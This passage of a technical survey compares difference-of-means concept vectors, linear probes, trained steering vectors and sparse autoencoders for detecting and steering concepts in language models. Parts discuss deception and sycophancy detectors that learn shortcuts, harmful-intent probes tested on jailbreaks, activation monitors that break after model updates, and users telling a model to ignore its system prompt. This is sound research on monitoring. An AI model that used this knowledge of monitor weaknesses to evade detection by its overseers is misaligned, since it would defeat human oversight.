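If alarming words separate the training groups cleanly, the probe relies on them almost entirely and fails when they stop being informative. When the words are only loosely related to the groups, the probe gives them little weight, while the difference of means still includes them at full strength. A near-perfect training score is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, especially with a probe. Similarly, Bajwa and Poesio's last-token probe for deception fell from 0.996 on familiar data to 0.571 on new data, while the difference of means fell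 from 0.948 to 0.696.

In addition, one member of each of their deception pairs contains an instruction to deceive, so the detectors may have learned to recognise a context that calls for deception rather than the lie itself. That would explain why the detectors did so much worse when the replies differed.

For sycophancy, the correlate is agreement. Bajwa and Poesio counted a reply as sycophantic only if it agreed with a false claim, but 29% of the candid replies in the training data correctly agreed with a true one. A detector that responded only to agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie with the rest, so its AUROC would be

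0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855

The best score on the arithmetic test was 0.879. If that test has a similar share of correct agreements, a detector of agreement alone would score almost as well. The best scores on familiar topics, about 0.976, must reflect more than detecting agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check whether their scores came from detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. That check would require comparing sycophantic replies only with correct agreements.

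Probes sometimes detect little more than simple baselines do. In the company-report study, a classifier using only words and word pairs was 85.6% accurate on governance, less than one percentage point below the best probe. In *Detection Without Correction*, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as probes or better in every model above 410 million parameters. A probe can still be useful there because it can flag a likely hallucination before the model writes anything.

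### Choosing a detector

With a few dozen matched pairs, a difference of means is the safer starting point because it has no penalty to tune and its direction is more stable. With a hundred or more varied labels from the setting where the detector will run, a regularised probe is usually worth training. Learned attention needs more data than a simple average, and Alfano and colleagues' results suggest that recurrent networks need tens of thousands of labels to be useful.

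When new data will differ from the training data in unknown ways, neither trained probes nor concept vectors are reliably better. A researcher can compute both from the same stored activations and compare them on several datasets that break the likely correlations between the label and other features of the training data. Adding a few labelled examples from the new setting can also help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 examples clearly improved their probes, and that with more examples the probes beat the best prompted language model.

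The amount of computation is rarely a reason to prefer a difference of means over a linear probe. Both require running the model on the same examples first, and fitting a logistic regression to the stored activations takes little computation by comparison. In use, both calculate one weighted sum per token. Collecting good labels takes the most effort, and a developer may need to repeat some of the work after each model update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that such monitors depend on how one particular version of a model represents information, which fine-tuning or compressing the model can change. A developer who keeps the labelled examples can easily recompute either kind of direction for the new version, but also needs to recheck the threshold for raising an alarm.

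## Do trained directions steer better than concept vectors?

A vector trained to change what a model writes usually steers better than a difference of means, while a trained probe's weights usually steer worse. Both are trained by gradient descent, but the probe is trained only to detect a concept in the model's activations.

### What each method optimises

A probe learns to predict labels. Let y be +1 for an example that shows the concept and −1 for one that doesn't. Logistic regression looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise the average of

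−log σ(y(w · h + b))

where h is the activation and σ is the logistic function. The model's output doesn't appear in this formula. Once the activations are stored, a researcher could delete every later layer and still get the same probe.

The difference of means ignores the output too, but it also has an objective. The result from Im and Li described earlier means that it is the vector v that minimises the average of

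‖h⁻ + v − h⁺‖²

over pairs of a negative activation h⁻ and a positive activation h⁺.

For a trained steering vector, the objective concerns text. The researcher collects replies that show the concept, adds v to the activations while the model processes them, and uses gradient descent to minimise

−[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …]

Each p is the probability that the steered model gives to the next token of the desired reply. If that token is "bridge", and steering raises its probability from 0.1% to 10%, its contribution to the total falls from 6.9 to 2.3. The gradient passes back through all the later layers, so v adapts to how those layers use the activation. Nora Belrose argued for the difference of means on the assumption that researchers don't know how the later layers work, and training on output supplies some of that information.

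### The AxBench comparison

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compares these methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tests each model at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from automatically written labels for SAE latents, such as "terms related to apple trees". Each concept has 144 training examples, of which half are replies that contain the concept and half are ordinary replies.

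To test steering, the benchmark gives the model ten general instructions per concept and tries a range of steering coefficients. Five instructions determine the best coefficient and the other five provide the score. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

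3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent essay on apple trees gets 0 if it ignores the question. A reply with a concept rating of 1 and 2 for each of the other ratings scores 1.5.

As detectors, the difference of means and the probe were almost equal, with mean AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. SAE latents reached only 0.695. The steering scores were very different:

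| Method | How it finds the direction | Mean steering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | no direction, only an instruction | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | training on the model's output | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | averaging activations | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | training to rebuild activations | 0.165 |
| Probe | training on labels | 0.098 |

*AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which trains one direction for both detection and steering. The method adds the direction to the model's activations while the model processes a desired reply, and adjusts the direction to make that reply more likely. The direction's highest readings on the text set the strength of the addition. A penalty keeps the other readings small, so that only a few relevant tokens produce high ones.

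A method could average about 0.239 by scoring 1.5 on 16% of its replies and 0 on the rest, so this mean doesn't imply that a typical reply was slightly steered.

### Why equally good detectors steer so differently

A likely cause of the probe's low score is the side effect of steering with a filter, described earlier. If the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the difference of means, each unit of movement along the difference of means comes with 3.2 units at right angles to it. This extra movement can spoil a reply's fluency without lowering the probe's AUROC. Weak steering doesn't explain the low score, because the benchmark chose the best coefficient for each method.

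This doesn't explain why ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. One likely reason is that activations on text about apple trees differ from other activations partly in ways that don't affect what the model writes next. Suppose the difference of means is (3, 1), where the first number represents what the text so far is about and the second makes the model write about apple trees. Training on output would find (0, 1). Raising the second number by 3 takes a push of length 3 with the trained vector. With the difference of means, it takes a push of (9, 3), which has length 9.5. If the original activation has length 10 and is at right angles to both pushes, then after the result is rescaled to length 10, the original content keeps 96% of its strength with the trained vector and 73% with the difference of means.

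Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of a concept vector strongly affects which word the model outputs, which is some evidence for this.

The training examples also put the difference of means at a disadvantage. The replies with the concept answered different instructions from the replies without it, so subtracting the means cancelled less of the unrelated content than it would have with matched pairs. In the rough model used earlier, 72 unmatched examples per group give a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the true direction, while 72 matched pairs would give about 0.98. However, ReFT-r1 learned from the same examples, so poor matching cannot be the whole explanation.

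### What the benchmark leaves out

Both Gemma models are small by current standards, and replies were limited to 128 tokens. Most of the concepts are narrow topics that a model can mention in a sentence, unlike behaviours such as deceiving a user or deferring to a mistaken belief. Training on output has an obvious advantage when the goal is to produce particular words. That advantage may be smaller for behaviours that take many forms, because a few dozen sample replies cover only a small share of them. Bajwa and Poesio's results on such behaviours, described in the previous section, mostly favoured the difference of means over probes, but they did not test vectors trained on output.

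How well steering works also varies by concept, which the averages don't show. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of how well the two groups of activations separate correlate strongly with how well steering works, even after controlling for the layer and the dataset. In *AxBench*, the difference of means separated the groups well but steered poorly. The two results are compatible, because a correlation across datasets can show where a vector will work relatively well without showing that it will work as well as one found by a different method.

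Prompting is hard to beat because developers train chat models heavily to follow instructions. Wu, who helped create the benchmark, therefore argues in the blog post *On representation steering* (2025) that researchers should always start by comparing a steering method with a simple prompt. Wu also questions the usual claim that vectors are worth using because they need few resources. A 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory a model uses to store a 4,096-token context. A vector takes up far less, but the absolute saving is small.

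If a vector scores lower than prompting, that is a good reason not to use it to make a chatbot mention apple trees. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent apple trees along that direction, because a prompt can influence every layer and token in ways that adding one fixed vector cannot.

### Better objectives for trained vectors

Later work narrowed the gap with prompting by changing the training objective. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started from BiPO, a 2024 method that trains a vector on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. BiPO trains the vector to make the first reply more likely relative to the second, measuring both changes against the unsteered model. When the vector is applied with a negative coefficient, the training favours the second reply instead.

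Wu and colleagues argued that the comparison with the unsteered model holds the vector back, because the desired replies are often ones that model finds very unlikely. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is an example. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), instead increases

(β / length of A) × log p(A) − (1 / length of B) × log p(B)

where A is the reply with the concept, B is the ordinary reply, and both probabilities come from the steered model. The weight β is the gap between log p(B) and log p(A) in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. The less likely A was before steering, the more weight it gets.

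A second term trains the same vector to suppress the concept. It projects the vector out of every activation that has a positive component along it and rewards the model for preferring B. Training also uses a new random coefficient each time, which made it much more stable.

The table shows the steering scores for methods that add a single vector, with layers in brackets. "Text only" is the plain objective from the start of this section, with the same random coefficients.

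| Method | Gemma 2 2B (10) | Gemma 2 2B (20) | Gemma 2 9B (20) | Gemma 2 9B (31) | Gemma 3 12B (22) | Gemma 3 27B (24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Text only | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | not tested | not tested |
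| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | not tested | not tested |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | not tested | not tested |

RePS averages 0.72 over the four Gemma 2 columns, about 80% of prompting's score, and beats prompting in one of them. BiPO averages 0.19, below the difference of means, although its vectors also come from gradient descent on the model's output. Training can therefore lose its advantage when the objective is poor.

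The Gemma 3 tests covered only 100 concepts, used an expanded dataset and allowed replies of up to 768 tokens, so their higher scores don't show that larger models are easier to steer. The best single vector scored about 82% as high as prompting. More elaborate edits with four trained directions did worse than a single vector in both Gemma 3 models, though Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search for good settings might change this.

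The comparison with the difference of means is uneven. Wu and colleagues took its scores from *AxBench*, which used unmatched examples, but trained their own vectors on matched pairs they had created. They also tried 72 combinations of settings for each trained method on Gemma 2. A difference of means computed from the matched pairs might score higher, although ReFT-r1's lead on the unmatched examples suggests that it would still trail the trained vectors.

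Users cannot easily override a trained vector, which gives it a clear advantage over a prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that each told the model to avoid something in its replies. Users then told the model to ignore its system prompt. With the rule at the start of the prompt, the suppression score was 0.427 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.275 for the 27B model. With a RePS vector applied in reverse, the scores were higher, at 0.870 and 0.734. Without an attack, prompting suppressed ordinary concepts better, scoring 1.297 and 1.258 compared with 1.035 and 1.031 for the vectors.

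Trained vectors can also do more than introduce a topic. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of reasoning models, cites earlier work in which trained vectors matched the performance of fully fine-tuned models.

ZhiW improved Astra's edit by keeping its averaged direction and training only the steering strength. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from better control over when and how strongly to steer.

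### One vector for four tasks

A vector can steer well without representing a concept. In November 2026, Hewitt used this to build vectors that contradict the linear representation hypothesis, in the two experiments mentioned earlier. Each experiment violates one of the properties in Chris Olah's statement of the hypothesis.

The single direction v steers for four tasks, one of which is to write replies with negative sentiment. The direction breaks "intensity as scaling", the expectation that a larger coefficient produces more of the same behaviour, because a larger coefficient on v produces a different behaviour.

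Adding v₁ and v₂ steers the model towards an unrelated third task instead of combining the first two, so the pair is a counterexample to "composition as addition".

A few simple neurons are enough to produce both effects. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold and then rises in proportion, and write r(z) for the larger of z and 0. If x is the activation's component along v, three such neurons can compute

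r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

This is 0 when x is 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, and is 0 again from 3 onwards. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5, combined in the same way, respond most strongly when x is 4. Steering to x = 2 then triggers a different behaviour from steering to x = 4. The second effect occurs in a neuron that computes r(x₁ + x₂ − 3). If v₁ raises x₁ from 0 to 2 and v₂ does the same for x₂, neither activates the neuron alone, but together they do. Language models need responses of this kind to handle phrases like "hot dog", whose meaning isn't just the meanings of its words combined.

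### Are averages more natural than trained vectors?

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. The linear representation hypothesis is about concepts that a model represents when it processes ordinary text. Gradient descent searched thousands of dimensions for directions with strange effects, and it may have found some that ordinary text never activates. A difference of means is computed from activations that real text produced. Africa's *Some intuitions on steering vectors* (2026) explains why we should expect such vectors to work. According to Hewitt, part of its argument is that they are natural in some sense.

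Hewitt sees some merit in this intuition but rejects the distinction. Trained vectors steer better than averages and damage the text less, and the average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object. Hewitt therefore asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

A vector can steer a model effectively without being one the model uses when nobody is steering it. In 2024, jacob g w, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, reported finding multiple steering vectors in one model that produced very similar behaviour. If several directions all work, their success alone can't show which of them, if any, the model normally uses.

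The point about averages is partly right. If activations have 1,600 numbers that each vary with a standard deviation of 1, a typical activation lies about 40 units from its group's average, so the model almost never produces one close to it. But steering adds the difference between two averages to a real activation, rather than replacing the activation with an average. If the distributions of the positive and negative groups differ only in their averages, adding this difference to the negative activations gives them exactly the same distribution as the positive ones.

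This suggests that an edit could be called natural if it turns activations from one kind of real text into activations that look like those from another. A difference of means with a coefficient of 1 meets this definition when the two clouds of activations have the same shape. It usually doesn't with a coefficient of 4, or when the text is unlike the examples. The definition applies to a vector and a coefficient together, so a direction can be natural at one strength but not at another. One could apply it to Hewitt's vector by checking whether any of the four strengths produces activations like those from ordinary text.

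A direction estimated from averages can still differ from the concept's true direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this with synthetic data in superposition, where they knew the true direction of each feature. The better the two groups separated, the more closely the estimated direction matched the true one. This supports using averages from well-separated data. But the synthetic features were constructed as directions, so the test cannot show that a language model's concepts are also directions.

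Hewitt's experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals, so the non-linear responses they revealed could also occur when steering with a difference of means. The experiments don't show how often that happens, and Hewitt acknowledges that they don't rule out some directions being truly linear.

The evidence on whether difference-of-means vectors can be combined is mixed. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors for reported and actual risk-taking, when combined, had roughly the sum of their separate effects, but Hewitt cites two studies that had difficulty steering reliably towards several concepts at once. A direct test would compute difference-of-means vectors for many behaviours, apply them at a range of coefficients and in pairs, and check every reply for all the behaviours, including unintended ones.

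## How do concept vectors compare with sparse autoencoders?

A researcher chooses a concept before computing its vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds thousands of unlabelled directions, and people or language models then work out what each one represents. When someone can already name the concept, probes and differences of means have usually detected it better than SAE latents have. Latents can steer a model about as well as some trained methods, but only if the researcher chooses them carefully. The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

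### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one number per latent. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each row of W is one latent's detector, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the latents' directions. The offsets b and c are also learned. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, σ zeroes every value below a threshold learned for that latent. Another common design keeps only the k largest values. According to Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, training minimises

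‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few latents, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, let each detector equal its direction, with no offsets and a threshold of 4.5. The activation (3.2, 4.1) gives detector values of 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2, so only the third latent is active. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), with a squared error of 0.01. The other two latents could have rebuilt it exactly, but if λ is 0.1 per active latent, using both would give a loss of 0.2, while the third latent alone gives 0.11, including its error. The SAE therefore discards the remainder, (0.08, −0.06), and a classifier that uses only the latents can't detect anything in that remainder.

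The detectors are filters and the directions are patterns, in the sense that Haufe and colleagues gave those words. Jørgensen and Hansen cite that work to explain why they steer with a latent's direction and not with its detector. They set latent i to a chosen value α and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The rest of the reconstruction cancels, so the edit is

h → h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

This is ordinary steering along a fixed direction, with a coefficient that depends on how active the latent already is. It differs from steering with a concept vector in where the direction comes from.

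### What each method costs and can find

Finding a concept vector takes little more compute than running the model on the examples. For Gemma 2 9B, the vector is a list of 3,584 numbers. An SAE with 131,072 latents for the same activations has about 940 million weights, and each layer needs its own SAE. Someone has to train the SAE before it can be used, but everyone can then reuse it for any number of concepts.

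The latents also need labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a language model texts that strongly activate a latent and texts that don't, and the model describes what the first group has in common. To check the label, they have a model mark which texts fit it, then compare the marks with the latent's actual values. Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that picked out Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989.

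A concept vector can only show whether and where a model represents the concept the researcher had in mind, while an SAE provides a list of latents to browse. That list is neither complete nor unique. Paulo and Belrose (2026), cited by Jørgensen and Hansen, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier that reads only a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach, called sparse probing, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each text.

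To build an SAE probe, they encoded the training activations and ranked the latents by

| mean zᵢ on positive examples − mean zᵢ on negative examples |

The experiment trained a logistic regression on only the top 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents. It ranked the latents by difference of means, a method also used to find concept vectors, but computed it on latents instead of activations.

To imitate what a practitioner would do, the researchers tried five ordinary methods on each task, including logistic regression on the raw activations, and kept the one with the best validation score. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUROC fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average benefit when the training set was very small, down to two examples, or had very unequal numbers of positive and negative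 examples. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, and one of the eight such datasets, where the task was to detect the phrase "living room", shows why. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. It represented the English phrase rather than the kind of room, so it was not active on the French phrase. Latents that matched the training labels by accident seem to have been a smaller problem. When the researchers kept only the latents that a language model ranked as most relevant, AUROC on the new data rose by only 0.02 on this task and 0.05 on another.

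Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can easily make SAEs look better than they are. On 60 of the datasets, they built SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text. These beat ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of the datasets. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods included an attention probe, which can also use every token.

These experiments compare SAEs with trained classifiers and do not test the difference of means as a detector. *AxBench* tested it and found that it detected concepts far better than individual latents did.

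### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a safety task, detecting whether a user is asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included jailbreaks absent from training. It also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the words of a dangerous request, so a detector could not rely on alarming words.

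A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. The best single latent did worse, though it sometimes came close after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat conversations. Classifiers that combined five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than the linear probe on new data. The researchers had expected the opposite. Part of the gap came from information lost in the SAE's reconstructions, since a probe trained on them did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations.

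The SAE did help with the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training groups seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any probe, so the linear probe's success is partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing, where a punctuation latent led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of general text also gave its highest scores to punctuation.

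The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the probing result, but also because other groups had failed to beat simple methods with SAEs and because SAEs had known flaws. Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors than a linear probe, so the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small performance gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the latents missed the concept.

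Marks is right that performing worse than a probe doesn't prove a dictionary is bad. But the "living room" case supports the DeepMind view, because the latent itself was narrower than the concept named in its label.

### Answerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, to select latents in Gemma 2 and to train linear probes, then tested both on four other datasets.

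On SQuAD, at layer 31, the probes were right about 90% of the time and the best latents about 80%. Neither transferred consistently to other datasets. Both did well on equations, where the unanswerable ones contained an unknown variable. A few latents also did well on questions about the age of a famous or invented person, but the linear probe did badly on these. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

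The SAE contained good latents for some of the datasets on which the selected ones failed, but a search on SQuAD could not find them. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. An SAE user therefore needs labelled examples from the new setting as much as someone with a probe or a concept vector does. With those examples, recomputing a difference of means is as easy as choosing another latent.

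### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results are weak evidence about what SAEs do best, because tasks like detecting basketball players or making a model talk about a bridge start from a known concept. SAEs should be most useful for finding unknown concepts, for example when a researcher wants to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

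A difference of means between popular and unpopular headlines would give one direction that mixes every reason a headline might be popular. An SAE trained on headlines had separate latents for protests, economic inequality, direct requests and many other subjects, so a researcher could check whether each one predicts clicks. The researcher may already know these ideas well, but does not have to guess beforehand which ones matter.

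The distinction fits the evidence, since the failures described above all involve concepts chosen in advance. But that evidence doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Marks reports that a plain semantic search of the training data was a strong competitor in an auditing game, where teams look for a model's hidden objective. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs and no compute-heavy training beforehand.

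Marks is more interested in cases where the concept is known but no examples isolate it. If every formal message a researcher can collect is also long, neither an average nor a probe can separate formality from length. An SAE trained on general text may have a separate latent for each, in which case the researcher can ignore the one for length. Marks and colleagues used this approach, without gender labels, to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task too, so it was an easier test than it had seemed.

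### Choosing latents by their effect on output

In *AxBench*, single latents steered worse than the difference of means and much worse than vectors trained on output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the choice of latents. Researchers usually label a latent by the text that activates it, but amplifying the latent may make the model write something different. In Gemma 2, a latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, amplifying a latent for hair in layer 22 made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

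Their output score measures this effect directly:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, and note the 20 tokens it raises most.
2. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly.
3. Find the likeliest of the 20 tokens, with probability p and rank r among all V tokens in the vocabulary, and compute (1 − r/V) × p.
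4. Subtract the same quantity for the unedited model.

If "hair" becomes the most likely next token with a probability of 80%, the score is about 0.8. The calculation needs no labelled examples. High scores were rare in early layers and common in the last third of the model.

The table gives steering scores on *AxBench* for Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights.

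| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE latents, original *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, the filtered latents beat both the difference of means and ReFT-r1. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report that they reach 90.7% of the best method's performance, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the latents reach 86.7% of its score.

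These comparisons favour the latents in two ways. First, the latents were rerun with different instructions and a different language model as judge, while the other methods' scores come from the original benchmark. This change produced three-quarters of the improvement at layer 31, before any filtering. Second, the filtered average covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500. A difference of means would also look better if researchers dropped the concepts for which it worked badly, and the filter doesn't help someone who needs one of the dropped concepts.

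Clear labels also don't reliably predict good steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well language models could describe the SAEs' latents. The rank correlation between this measure and steering performance was only 0.30. If two of the SAEs are picked at random, the one with the more interpretable latents steers better about 65% of the time.

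Wang and colleagues instead chose latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence, measured as the average of −log p over the k most likely next tokens. Latents that caused a large change in either direction steered best. Choosing these latents raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, while choosing by output score gave 0.23–0.29. They report an average advantage of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages for the three models imply 13% to 41%. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

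### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the problem was with the labels rather than the latents. *AxBench* checks whether the steered text contains the concept named in the label, so a latent that steers perfectly towards baseball scores zero if it is labelled "numbers in tables".

To get better labels, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which each latent was active. They looked for latents whose share was high on posts with a certain tag and low on other posts. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

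In tests on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these latents steered about as well on several forums as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better.

The concepts were probably easier than the original ones, since they were common topics that users had chosen as tags, and prompting also scored higher on them than on automatically labelled concepts. Easier concepts can't fully explain the improvement, because the latents nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their old automatic labels, so the procedure found better latents as well as better names. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

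Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is mainly useful in research, for checking whether a latent's label is accurate.

### An agent that reads both ends

In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues used an AI agent to make the selection in *From Input to Output*. For each latent, the agent finds text that activates it, then amplifies the latent to see which tokens become more likely. It describes both the text and the tokens, and revises the description when tests contradict it. The agent uses about 760,000 tokens per latent, so describing all 16,384 latents in one of the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs would take about 12 billion.

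The descriptions confirm that a latent's input and output often differ in meaning. Among the 215 latents for which the agent had good descriptions of both, the input and output had the same meaning in only 29% and were related but distinct in 64%. The researchers found no connection in the remaining 7%. One latent in the related but distinct group was active on text about tourism and made the model more likely to name places such as Malibu and Kauai.

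A language model then used these descriptions to judge which latents would steer towards their *AxBench* concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, the steering score with this filter, averaged over stricter and looser versions, was 23% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with Arad and colleagues' output score, which therefore did slightly worse than no filter. Liu and colleagues point out that they used a smaller model, a different judge and a different rule for setting the steering coefficient. Their result therefore doesn't refute the one on Gemma 2 9B, but it shows that a method for choosing latents may not carry over to another model.

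The gains are also small in absolute terms. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so the agent's selection averages about 0.17. The difference of means scored 0.178 for the same model and layer in the original benchmark, without an SAE or an agent.

### How labels bring the two methods together

Once a researcher uses labelled examples to choose a latent, the SAE is no longer an unsupervised alternative to a concept vector. One can write down how the two are related. Every activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e. Averaging over the positive examples, averaging over the negative ones and subtracting gives

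v = (difference in mean z₁)d₁ + (difference in mean z₂)d₂ + … + (difference in mean e)

So the difference of means is a weighted sum of all the latents' directions, plus whatever the SAE fails to capture. The weights are the same differences that Kantamneni and colleagues used to rank latents. Choosing the latent with the largest difference keeps only one term of the sum.

Choosing one of a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 latents leaves little room to overfit the examples, so a handful of them may be enough. But this works only if the autoencoder's dictionary contains a direction close to the concept. A concept vector computed as a difference of means can point in any direction, so it doesn't depend on a dictionary, but it also includes every other difference between the examples with and without the concept.

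### Cleaning and splitting concept vectors

A compromise is to keep the terms that belong to the concept and drop the others. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) strengthens the latents that best separate the positive examples from the negative ones before computing the vector. Steering success was 4–16% higher than with vectors computed without this step.

Keeping only the largest differences removes random differences better than systematic ones. In the earlier example, the concept vector (1, 2, 2) was the sum of (1, 2, 0) for formality and (0, 0, 2) for length. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each. The formality term has magnitude 2.24 and the length term has magnitude 2, so a rule that keeps the largest differences keeps both. To get (1, 2, 0), somebody has to identify the length latent from its label and drop it, so the result depends on how accurate the labels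 are.

Splitting a vector into latents can also show what it contains. Encoding the examples and then subtracting their latents works better than encoding the finished vector, because the encoder's thresholds suit whole activations, not differences between them. The encoder's outputs also can't be negative, although a formality vector may well contain a negative amount of slang. Joad and colleagues used latents in this way to find what different kinds of refusal share. However, a small part of a vector may matter most, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they split concept vectors with the Jacobian lens.

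### Single neurons

The input weights of each MLP neuron in a transformer already act as a detector, and its output weights act as a direction. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers used single neurons as detectors and steering vectors without training anything new. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If that holds widely, a researcher could use a few labelled examples to choose a neuron, as with an SAE latent, without having to train an SAE.

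In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey wrote in the announcement that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that there has been more progress on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
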